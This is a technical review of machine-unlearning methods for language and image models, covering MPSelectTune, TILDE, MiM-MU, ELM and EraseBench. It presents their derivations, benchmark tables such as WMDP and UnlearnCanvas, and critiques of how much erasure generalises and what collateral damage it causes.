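The self-written set erased everything in the test and did far less damage. Mistral's average on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 59.9% with the self-written set and NPO, and to 45.0% with gradient ascent on Wikipedia text. Gradient ascent did almost as well as NPO when both used the self-written set, so the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of loss. The pattern was similar for invented authors that the models had learned about through fine-tuning. Llama kept 70% of its facts about other authors with the self-written set, but 17% after NPO on the original text.

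Part of the advantage could come from using the model's own words, regardless of how varied the text is. In a partial test of this, Mistral kept 33% of its facts about other people after gradient ascent on the self-written explanations alone, compared with 12% after training on Wikipedia text. Adding the triplets, which are short, separate facts, raised this to 84%. The model's own wording therefore helped a little, and the triplets helped much more. According to Yamashita and colleagues, explanations alone suppress individual facts slowly, so training has to run longer and does more damage.

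The test prompts are worded differently from the training text. For names, Yamashita and colleagues blanked out the target's name in Wikipedia passages and asked the model to fill it in. The two baselines had trained on those passages, which gave them an advantage in this test. For facts, the prompts came from a published collection of paraphrased templates, with the answer left blank.

But the tests use only fill-in-the-blank questions. They leave out multiple-choice questions, spelled-out answers, translations and multi-step reasoning, the formats where forgotten facts tend to return. Yamashita and colleagues also chose the best number of training rounds separately for each target, which would be harder to do without knowing the test results. The zeros in the table are therefore good evidence of forgetting across rewordings in one format, but they do not establish that the concepts were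 erased.

### Training on the prompt that leaks most

If some types of prompt reveal a concept more readily than others, a developer can find the type that reveals it most and concentrate on that. *MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In most of its experiments, the concept is a label such as gender or race. In one, the model reads a short biography and must give the person's profession correctly while losing the ability to state their gender.

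Each prompt contains instructions, some solved examples and a new biography, and asks for both answers. Nag and colleagues create 12 types of prompt by varying the number of examples (two to five) and how they choose them (at random, half by similarity to the new biography and half at random, or as a mix of the most and least similar). In the first stage, they train on all 12 types. In the second, they find the type that still gives the highest accuracy on the concept and train on that type alone.

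If $L_C$ is the usual loss for predicting gender, the method minimises $1-\sigma(L_C)$. The gradient shrinks as the correct gender becomes unlikely, so training avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent. Other loss terms train the model to predict the correct profession, preserve its general language ability and keep its answers in the required format.

Without the format term, the model often answered with something other than "Male" or "Female", but between those two words it still favoured the correct one 72% of the time. It had learned to avoid the question while keeping the information, and a test of only its written answers would have missed this.

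Llama-2 originally identified gender correctly in 93% of biographies, where guessing would give 50%. After the first stage, the average fell to 62%, but the worst prompt type still reached 72%. The second stage lowered the average to 56% and the worst case to 63%. Accuracy on professions stayed close to 100%. Training on one prompt type therefore reduced leakage through others. But the second stage also doubled the training time, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the choice of prompt.

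Nag and colleagues also trained on half of the prompt types and tested on the other half. Accuracy on gender averaged 58% after the first stage and 56% after the second. But the unseen types differ from the training types only in the number of solved examples and how the program picked them. Because the instructions and answer format are the same, this is a weak test of whether forgetting carries over to a differently worded question.

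The edited model also probably hasn't forgotten gender in any broad sense. The biographies contain words such as "she" and "his", yet in one example the model reads about a chiropractor called "she" and answers "Male". Training favors such answers because the loss is lowest when the model always gives the wrong label. With only two options, anyone who noticed that the answers were consistently wrong could reverse them. The edited model's accuracy, however, stayed slightly above chance.

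An experiment on hazardous knowledge is closer to ordinary concept unlearning. Nag and colleagues paired general science questions with WMDP questions on biological weapons, all multiple choice with four options. Llama-3.1's accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 61% to 32% after the first stage and to 30% after the second, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 68% to 75%. The test used the same multiple-choice format as training, so a model that had only learned to choose the wrong letter could get the same score.

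## Targets that score every output for the concept

Even a long, varied reference set can miss some ways of asking for a concept. A developer can instead choose a function that scores any output for how strongly it expresses the concept, then make high-scoring outputs improbable. The score depends only on the output, so it applies whatever the prompt.

### The closest distribution below a limit

Low scores are not enough of a goal by themselves, since a model that drew only grey squares would achieve them. In TILDE (July 2026), George and colleagues therefore look for the distribution that stays closest to the original while its average score stays below a limit. Let *E*(*x*) ≥ 0 be the score of an image *x*, π(*y*) the share of requests that use the prompt *y*, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The problem is

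$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y))\big] \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}[E(x)] \le \delta.$$

The standard way to solve it uses Lagrange multipliers, one (β) for the limit and one for each prompt, λ(*y*), to make that prompt's probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to *p*(*x* | *y*) to zero gives

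$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)} + 1 + \beta E(x) + \lambda(y) = 0.$$

Only the third term depends on the image, so after exponentiating and rescaling,

$$p^*(x\mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},$$

where *Z*(*y*) makes the total one. This is called an exponential tilt. The problem is convex, so there is no other solution.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first shows the concept, and its penalty β*E* is 3. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, its weight falls from 0.80 to 0.04, and the other two weights stay the same. Dividing by the new total, 0.24, gives new probabilities of 0.166, 0.625 and 0.208, which preserves the 3 to 1 ratio between the two outputs without the concept.

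The tilt lowers the odds of the concept by the same factor at every prompt, here about 20, so the final probability depends on the original one. A prompt that originally produced the concept 99% of the time would still produce it 83% of the time under the same penalty, and getting it below 1% would take a penalty of about 9.2. If every output at a prompt had the same score, the penalty would cancel out in *Z*(*y*) and nothing would change. The limit δ is also an average, so a rare prompt can keep producing the concept without pushing the average over the limit. Even the ideal target is therefore weaker than erasure unless the penalty is large.

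### Other targets for the same example

ESD also starts from a target distribution, in which a concept's images become less likely the more recognisable they are. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, derive this target and two others from constrained problems like the one above. Each keeps the new distribution *p* close to the original, *q*, while separating it from $q_u$, the distribution of images that express the concept. They differ in how they measure the separation:

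- A lower limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_u)$ gives a ratio, $q^{1+\eta}/q_u^{\eta}$, which is ESD's target.
- A lower limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_u\,\|\,p)$, with closeness to *q* measured in the same direction, gives a difference, $q - \lambda q_u$. It corresponds to training with gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the rest.
- An upper limit on the average of $q_u(x)$ over the new model's outputs gives $q\,e^{-\lambda q_u}$, an exponential tilt whose score is the concept's own likelihood.

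In the three-output example, $q_u$ takes the values 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows each target at a strength that leaves the concept's probability between 0.17 and 0.28.

| Target | Concept | First harmless output | Second harmless output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Ratio (η = 2) | 0.275 | 0.181 | 0.544 |
| Difference (λ = 0.85) | 0.233 | 0.490 | 0.277 |
| Likelihood tilt (λ = 10/3) | 0.200 | 0.558 | 0.243 |
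| Tilt with zero score for harmless outputs | 0.166 | 0.625 | 0.208 |

Under the ratio, the rarest output becomes the most common because it is least like the concept. Dividing by $q_u$ has the most effect where $q_u$ is tiny, whereas $e^{-\lambda q_u}$ is close to 1 there and changes little. Khalafi and colleagues found the same difference in a model of three clusters of points. Removing one cluster with the ratio pushed the other two away from it, but the likelihood tilt left them in place.

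They also tested the two targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by removing horses from pictures of cowboys. At the same level of forgetting, the likelihood tilt kept the cowboys closer to those the original model drew. The test covers only one pair of concepts, and the target constrains only what the model draws for the retained concept. The result therefore shows that the tilt does less damage to the retained concept, but not that it makes forgetting work on more prompts.

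Khalafi and colleagues recommend that developers set the limits directly and let training find the weights, because a limit on the concept's likelihood has a clearer meaning than a weight such as β. Their algorithm raises the weight while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. When used to make a face generator forget three particular photographs, the algorithm gave more weight to those that were harder to remove and disturbed the model less than equal weights did. They warn that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal target, especially when the limit is strict or the concept is closely entangled with others.

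### Scoring images with CLIP

TILDE's score starts from the average CLIP similarity *s* between an image and a few descriptions of the target. Below the threshold τ the score is zero, and above it

$$E(x) = \lambda\big(e^{\alpha(s-\tau)} - 1\big).$$

The scale λ includes the multiplier β. George and colleagues set α to 10 and τ to between 0.20 and 0.22, depending on the type of concept. They tried scales from 0.5 to 5 and found that results were most sensitive to this setting. This sensitivity follows from the formula. With τ at 0.22, an image with a similarity of 0.32 has a penalty of 1.72λ, so a scale of 1 divides its odds by less than six, while a scale of 5 divides them by more than 5,000.

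The threshold matters just as much. Without it, TILDE removed Pikachu from every image, but only 8% of prompts for related characters still worked, compared with 76% with the threshold. For unrelated prompts, the share fell from 88% to 49%. The penalties on harmless images don't cancel out, as a constant penalty would, because these images differ in how much they resemble Pikachu. Other cartoon creatures probably score higher than landscapes, so a tilt without a threshold would suppress them too. George and colleagues recommend setting the threshold, τ, at about the 90th to 95th percentile of scores for harmless images, so 5% to 10% of those images still incur a penalty.

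### Turning the score into a training signal

A diffusion model produces an image through many small steps and never computes its probability directly, so training cannot simply multiply that probability by $e^{-E}$. TILDE spreads the correction over the steps with a technique called a residual ∇-GFlowNet. Let $F_t(x_t)$ measure how much of what the model could still draw from the noisy image $x_t$ would escape the penalty. The new model should favour steps that lead to higher values:

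$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)} = \frac{F_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{F_t(x_t)}.$$

Multiplying these ratios along a whole path cancels every intermediate *F* and leaves $F_0/F_T$. If $F_0$ equals $e^{-E}$ and $F_T$ is the same for all starting noise, the finished images follow the tilted distribution exactly.

Nobody knows *F* in advance, so training estimates the direction in which it increases:

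1. The model generates an image from a training prompt, and the program selects a tenth of the denoising steps.
2. At each selected step, the denoiser predicts what the finished image will look like, and CLIP scores the prediction.
3. The gradient of that score gives the direction that would reduce the penalty, and a small extra network learns a correction to it.
4. Training adjusts the denoiser until its departure from the original matches this direction.

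If the predicted image scores below the threshold, the gradient is zero, so the score does not change the denoiser. Training takes three to five hours per concept on one A100 processor, compared with less than a minute for UCE.

George and colleagues acknowledge that zero training loss would not guarantee the right distribution, because matching gradients is a weaker condition than satisfying the ratio above. The proof's assumption about $F_T$ is also only approximate, since some starting noise leads to the concept more often than other noise.

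In an experiment on erasing Pikachu, George and colleagues used the same score as a reward to maximise, rather than to define a target distribution. The model forgot Pikachu almost as well (0.98, against 0.99 for TILDE), but unrelated prompts worked only 33% of the time. Maximising a reward favours the few images with the best scores, while TILDE's tilt keeps all harmless images in their original proportions.

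### How TILDE compares

George and colleagues compared TILDE with ten other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated eight images for each of 20 new prompts per concept and asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the concept was present. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of images without the target. The second and third are the percentages that correctly show related and unrelated concepts. The unedited model's accuracy was 89%.

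| Method | Objects | Characters and celebrities | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74 / 58 / 79 | 97 / 36 / 77 | 55 / 81 / 84 |
| ESD-x | 77 / 58 / 78 | 98 / 23 / 55 | 70 / 71 / 82 |
| UCE | 62 / 87 / 83 | 92 / 57 / 67 | 29 / 93 / 87 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 59 / 87 | 86 / 72 / 87 |
| MACE | 44 / 79 / 83 | 99 / 17 / 22 | 100 / 3 / 1 |
| DUO | 91 / 76 / 88 | 97 / 46 / 86 | 56 / 49 / 87 |
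| TILDE | 97 / 72 / 86 | 99 / 64 / 87 | 88 / 76 / 84 |

TILDE is the only method in the table that forgot at least 88% in every category and kept at least 64% of related concepts. It needed no retain set, and it came closest to a retain-only model on FADE, a measure of distance between distributions, though UCE was nearly as close.

The results for single concepts are more mixed. DUO matched or beat TILDE on all three measures for apples, bananas and cats, and its lower average for forgetting objects comes from golf balls and dogs. Concept Ablation forgot Van Gogh's style as well as TILDE did (95%) and kept more of the related styles (81% against 75%). It also forgot the cartoon style better (97% against 82%). An explicit target distribution therefore seems to make results more consistent across concepts, but a well-chosen anchor can do better for a particular concept.

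Some of the baselines look weaker than they should. ESD-x scores zero for Pikachu on every measure except forgetting, including text-image similarity, which suggests a failed run. Leaving Pikachu out raises ESD-x's average for related characters from 23% to 30% and for unrelated concepts from 55% to 73%. MACE left named objects in 56% of images here, but in only 1.4% when Wei and colleagues tested it on a different set of objects. Its near-zero retention for styles means the edited model could draw almost nothing correctly. Different settings could explain much of this, so the table is stronger evidence that TILDE works than it is that TILDE beats every rival by the margins shown.

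TILDE also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer design that the original ESD cannot edit. After George and colleagues used TILDE to remove Pikachu, the character appeared in 1% of images, and 73% of the images of related characters were still correct.

### The image model as its own classifier

A diffusion model already contains information about which images fit which prompts, so it can provide the score without CLIP. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose to minimise the probability that a classifier would assign the concept *c* to the edited model's own images:

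$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p(c\mid x)].$$

By Bayes' rule, *p*(*c* | *x*) is proportional to *p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*(*x*). The logarithm of this ratio measures how much information the image and the concept's name share, which gives the method its name, MiM-MU, for mutual information minimisation. The original model can estimate this information by predicting the noise in a partly noised image twice, once with the name and once without:

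$$I(x,c) = \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_a) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_a, c)\rVert^2\,da,$$

where *a* is the noise level. If adding "Van Gogh" to the prompt changes the prediction for a picture, the picture contains something the model associates with Van Gogh.

Optimising this directly would mean computing gradients through the whole generation process and then through the original model as well. Cheng and colleagues instead work out which distribution training should reach. Among distributions that do not depend on the concept, they take the closest to the original to be what the model draws without a prompt. The loss they actually train with is

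$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2,$$

on noisy versions of a fixed set of images that show the concept.

This is ESD's loss with η = 0, and it also amounts to Concept Ablation with an empty prompt as the anchor. The derivation starts from every image the edited model could produce, but the final loss changes only the predictions made under the concept's own prompt. In practice, MiM-MU is therefore a prompt-level objective, and any effect on prompts that describe the concept without naming it must come from generalisation.

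Cheng and colleagues tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 painting styles and 20 objects with prompts of the form "A {object} in {artist} style". The table shows percentages, except for FID. SalUn trains only the parameters most relevant to the target and also trains on images the model should keep.

| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
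|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| MiM-MU | 80.1 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 49.1 |

MiM-MU kept over 90% of everything it was meant to keep, without using a retain set. But the forgotten style or object still appeared in almost a fifth of the images whose prompts named it. SalUn's average across the six percentages was slightly better (92.8% against 89.4%).

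SalUn's retain set gave less protection outside the benchmark. On everyday captions, FID (lower is better) rose from 37.3 before unlearning to 49.7 after SalUn, but fell to 34.4 after MiM-MU. MiM-MU did worse than SalUn on closely related concepts. After MiM-MU removed one bird species, the model drew similar species correctly 48% of the time, compared with 78% for SalUn, which had trained on pictures of them.

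MiM-MU's forgetting also survived further training better than SalUn's. Cheng and colleagues removed one style with each method, then trained the model on a random selection of other images. After eight passes through those images, the share of generated images free of the style had fallen from 97% to 86% with MiM-MU and from 89% to 13% with SalUn. This suggests that MiM-MU changed more than the model's immediate response to the style's name, though the experiment covers only one style.

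### A language model as its own classifier

For text, *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) uses the language model to score its own output. Its method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), takes its central idea from ESD. ELM compares how likely each word of a text is after two different introductions. One presents the text as the work of an expert on the concept ($c_-$) and the other as the work of a novice ($c_+$). A word that is much more likely after the expert introduction probably reflects expert knowledge.

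The target for each next token $x_t$, given the text before it, is

$$p^*(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

This is also an exponential tilt, with η in place of β. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under an expert to its probability under a novice.

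Suppose a passage about Harry Potter continues with "Hermione" with probability 0.85. The expert introduction raises this to 0.90 and the novice one lowers it to 0.60. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the target gives "Hermione" a probability of 0.49 with η = 1 and 0.14 with η = 2. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. At that value, a word that is only 1% more likely for the expert than for the novice has its weight divided by about 145, so very small differences determine the target probabilities. ELM's target therefore departs much further from the original distribution than TILDE's, and it has no threshold to protect harmless words.

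Other parts of the training have to provide that protection. ELM combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The first trains the model to match the tilted distribution at each position in texts about the concept. The second trains it to match its original predictions on other texts. The third trains it on continuations of texts about the concept, generated from the tilted distribution, so that it still writes readable sentences when someone asks about the topic. Training changes only a small set of added parameters in the early layers, where previous research had located much of a model's factual knowledge.

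Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on the biology and computer-security questions in WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. MMLU measures general knowledge. The ELM results for the two largest models come from training without the fluency loss term, which was unnecessary for them.

| Model | Method | Biology (%) | Security (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
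| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| | ELM | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 |
| | ELM | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 |

ELM brought every model close to random guessing and lowered general knowledge scores by about two points. It worked as well at 70 billion parameters as at seven billion, which is useful evidence because most unlearning experiments use small models.

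Removing one part at a time from the Zephyr version shows what each contributes. Without the retain loss, MMLU fell to 23.6%, slightly below guessing, so the model needed that loss to keep its general knowledge. Without the fluency loss, the model forgot just as well but wrote gibberish about the erased topics. When random targets replaced the tilted distribution, accuracy on the biology questions fell only to 57.9%, so the comparison between expert and novice mattered there. On the security questions, however, random targets were almost as effective as the tilted distribution (28.7%).

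The multiple-choice questions differ in format from the running text ELM trained on, so these results show some generalisation. But they may overstate it, because RMU did almost as well as ELM on Zephyr, and Peleg and colleagues found that models could still recall facts after RMU when they reversed the question.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained inside the model or could be recovered. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the model's internal activations did hardly better than chance at any layer. An automated search for text that would make the model answer failed after more than 5,000 steps, although 200 were enough for the original model. Further training on the forgotten texts raised biology accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original 64.4%, and some of that gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

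ELM did less well on Harry Potter. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, so the model kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy was 51.0% after RMU and 58.6% after an earlier method designed for these books.

### Prompts outside the training set

The formula for TILDE's target applies to every prompt, but training has to sample images from particular ones. George and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 30 prompts per concept (50, according to the paper's appendix). The example prompts for both training and the separate test set name the target, as in "pikachu in a forest". The results therefore show that forgetting carries over to new scenes that include the name. They don't show whether it carries over to descriptions that omit the name, such as "a round yellow mouse with red cheeks", which often bring a concept back after other edits.

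On its training prompts, TILDE penalises every output that shows the concept, whereas a pair objective penalises only the outputs on a list. Anchor methods have similar coverage, but adding prompts is harder because each one needs a suitable replacement, such as "a man waving" for "Henry Cavill waving". TILDE's score does not penalise images without the concept, so a developer can add descriptions, translations or even random captions without deciding what the model should draw instead.

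George and colleagues tried something close to this when they added prompts for related characters while training a model to forget Pikachu. Forgetting stayed at 0.99, and accuracy on related characters rose from 0.76 to 0.84. They did not report the same experiment with indirect requests for Pikachu. A varied reference set could supply such requests, so the two approaches would probably work better together than alone.

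ELM covers more prompts in training because the text before each token acts as a prompt. Its 5,000 biology passages, each up to 700 characters long, provide several hundred thousand prompts. All are in English, and Gandikota and colleagues did not test other languages, to which forgetting has often failed to carry over.

### When the scorer is wrong

An image that shows the concept but gets a low score becomes more likely after the tilt. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the scorer detects the concept in images with a combined probability of 0.75 and misses it in others with a combined probability of 0.05. A penalty of 3 on the detected images raises the probability of the missed ones to 0.17, because they share in the freed probability. A stronger penalty raises it further, up to a limit of 0.20. The tilt therefore cannot reduce the concept's total probability below that of the images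 the scorer misses.

False positives, such as CLIP mistaking a Monet for a Van Gogh, damage what the model should keep. George and colleagues expect CLIP to be good enough for the objects, characters and styles they tested, but suggest stronger classifiers for ambiguous concepts or ones that combine several elements.

Each scorer also defines the concept differently. MiM-MU's score depends on what the original model associates with a name, so a picture the model does not associate with that name contributes little. ELM separates expert from novice writing rather than harmful from harmless uses. A novice also knows less about ordinary microbiology, and accuracy on MMLU subjects close to the erased ones fell slightly.

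Training can make these weaknesses worse. TILDE follows CLIP's gradient, which could lead the model to images that lower the score while still showing the concept. The model's images also change during training, and Wei and colleagues found that an object classifier was much less reliable on images from edited models than on the original model's. A test that used the same scorer as training would miss both problems. George and colleagues trained with CLIP but tested with Qwen2.5-VL, which detected Pikachu in at most about 1% of images. For that character, at least, the model had not simply learned to lower the CLIP score while still showing the concept.

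## What else the model loses

Stopping a model from drawing horses under any prompt requires changing more of the model than stopping it from drawing them when prompted with the word "horse". The main objection to concept-level targets is that this larger change also affects donkeys, zebras and anything else the model represents similarly.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* tested two unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the one that removed more horses also did more damage to related animals. Before unlearning, prompts that suggested a horse without naming it, for example by mentioning a jockey or a saddle, produced one 75.5% of the time. ESD lowered this to 33.5%, and the model drew related animals correctly 81% as often as before. STEREO, which searches for embeddings that still produce the target and trains against those too, lowered it to 7.5%, but the model then drew related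 animals correctly only 15% as often as before.

### A lower bound on the damage

The paper argues that every method faces this trade-off, and derives a minimum for the damage:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The symbols describe activations at one layer of the denoiser. Each prompt produces a list of activations, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The horse region is the set of points for all the prompts that make the model draw a horse.

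- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the unlearned model still shows the target. Perfect erasure would make it zero.
- κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts' regions overlap. It measures entanglement.
- *L* is the most that the probability of drawing the concept can change when the activations move by one unit.
- γ is the average distance that unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.

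Suppose a prompt always produced a horse before unlearning and now does so with probability at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. The proof then assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that unlearning moves those activations just as far. Multiplying κ by (1 − ε)/*L* gives the bound.

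For horses, κ is about 0.81. Across hundreds of pairs of prompts, the probability of drawing a concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance, so *L* is about 0.174. With ε = 0.05, activations for horse prompts must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units, and those for other prompts must move by an average of at least 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.4 units. For castles, κ is only 0.27, so the minimum average for other prompts is 1.5 units. Accepting a horse in half of the images at the worst prompt (ε = 0.5) would lower the minimum average for horses from 4.4 to 2.3 units.

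The assumption about shares, which appears only in the full proof, is hard to accept. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, but the proof needs the share of prompts about other concepts that fall inside that region. The paper uses 65 concepts in its tests and identifies seven neighbours for horses. If only those seven overlap with horses, and prompts are spread evenly over the other 64 concepts, at most 11% of those prompts can fall in the overlap.

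It is also unclear whether activations in the overlap must move as far as those for horse prompts. A donkey prompt that never produces a horse already meets the requirement for erasure, so its activations don't have to move. An edit might not distinguish the two kinds of prompt at this layer, but the denoiser also receives information from the text and from other layers.

Measurements on models that had unlearned horses suggest that the lower bound of 4.4 is plausible for concepts closely related to horses, but less so as an average over everything else the model can draw. STEREO moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer by about 9.0 units, but those for castles and cars by only 2.1.

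If its assumptions hold, the bound means that perfectly erasing an entangled concept must change the activations for other concepts. A model that never draws horses might still draw donkeys perfectly, because activations can change without making a donkey less recognisable. A retain-only model might have very different activations from the original and still draw good donkeys, if its training set contained enough of them.

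The bound also depends on how thoroughly a method erases the concept, regardless of its objective. Methods with concept-level targets have a higher minimum only because they aim for a smaller ε.

### Thirteen methods compared

The paper tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table's third column gives the percentage of images without the target when the prompt named it. The last column shows how often the edited model drew closely related concepts correctly, as a percentage of the original model's rate. The figures are averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron's, which exclude castles because it could not be tested on them.

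| Method | How it works | Target absent | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits attention directly | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Changes the text embedding during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Trains away from the target | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Trains only neurons tied to the target | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | Balances forgetting and retention in training | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Trains added modules that protect other concepts | 99.6 | 71.9 |
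| AdvUnlearn | Trains on adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Filters the text embedding during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | Switches off internal features during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Steers away from the target during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Trains the most relevant parameters | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Repeats direct edits | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Trains against embeddings that revive the target | 99.8 | 18.0 |

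No method averaged both above 90% for forgetting and above 80% for keeping related concepts. The methods kept unrelated concepts, such as cactuses and jellyfish, much better, and all except STEREO kept more than 85% of them. The damage was therefore concentrated in concepts related to the target, as the theory predicts.

However, much of that damage was avoidable. CPE, SLD, RECE and STEREO all removed the named target from more than 99% of images, but CPE kept 72% of related concepts and STEREO only 18%. A minimum level of damage common to all methods cannot explain this gap. SAeUron removed the target less often than UCE and also kept fewer related concepts.

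In the single-concept results, three combinations passed both thresholds. SEOT and AdvUnlearn passed for castles, and ESD passed for snakes, one of five targets added later. Castles and snakes have the lowest values of κ, 0.27 and 0.37. No reported combination passed for a target with κ of 0.52 or more.

The effect of κ looks smaller within the five later targets. As κ rose from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, the average share of related concepts kept across four methods fell from 65% to 59%. The choice of method mattered far more. Even for castles, STEREO kept only 32% of related concepts, while SEOT kept 98%.

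A developer can estimate κ before unlearning anything, so it may help identify targets that will be hard to remove without other damage. Its exact value is less reliable because it varies with the denoising step. For castles, κ was 0.27 halfway through denoising but 0.77 a fifth of the way through, a difference that would almost triple the minimum damage. The ranking of concepts by κ was more stable.

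FLUX, a newer image model with a different denoiser and text encoder, has the same problem. After ESD removed dogs from 78% of its images, FLUX kept 36% of related concepts and 97% of unrelated ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept 94% of related concepts after ESD produced a similar level of forgetting. The two experiments trained different layers, so the difference may not come from the models. The paper's attempt to estimate κ for FLUX gave no useful result, and none of the paper's tests covered styles, people or harmful content.

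### Similar objects, artists and pairs

Concepts can be related in ways other than belonging to the same animal family. In *EraseBench*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of relation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased one concept and then asked the model for a related one: a similar-looking object (cat and cheetah), a similar artist (Van Gogh and Cézanne), another member of the same category (goldfish and koi), or the other half of a familiar pair (sun and moon).

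The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept, in per cent. The first two columns of results cover the erased objects and words for them or their varieties, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for "cat", so lower is better. In the other four, higher is better. Receler trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Other half of pair |
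|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least harm but left the erased object in 42% of images. The other four methods kept almost the same share of similar objects, between 64% and 66%, although they differed greatly in how well they removed synonyms. Receler left synonyms recognisable in 20% of images and ESD in 51%. Removing synonyms more thoroughly therefore caused no visible extra loss for objects, but it did for artists and categories, where Receler kept far less than ESD.

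Images that are still recognisable may be worse than before the edit. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of images of concepts that UCE should have preserved. The participants preferred the original model's image quality in 74% of their judgements and the edited model's in 10%. UCE had barely changed the classifier's results for similar objects, but a classifier can label a cheetah correctly even when its legs are in the wrong place.

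### Colours, materials and combinations

Unlearning can also disrupt how a model combines the parts of a prompt. Saha and colleagues used prompts that described the target and added another object, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". Even the unedited model sometimes gave the target's colour, size or material to the second object, and CLIP detected this attribute leakage in 35.0% of images. After the target was erased, the rate rose to 52.1% with UCE and 61.1% with SPM, with the other four methods in between. Measurements with three question-answering models showed similar increases.

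The model's attention maps, which show which parts of an image each word influences, suggest a reason. When an edit removed a wooden bench from a picture that also contained a bird, the word "wooden" was still in the prompt. Its influence moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. However, a model that had never learned what a bench was might do the same, and the study has no such retain-only model for comparison. Leakage also didn't always increase with forgetting. RECE removed the target more often than SPM but caused less leakage.

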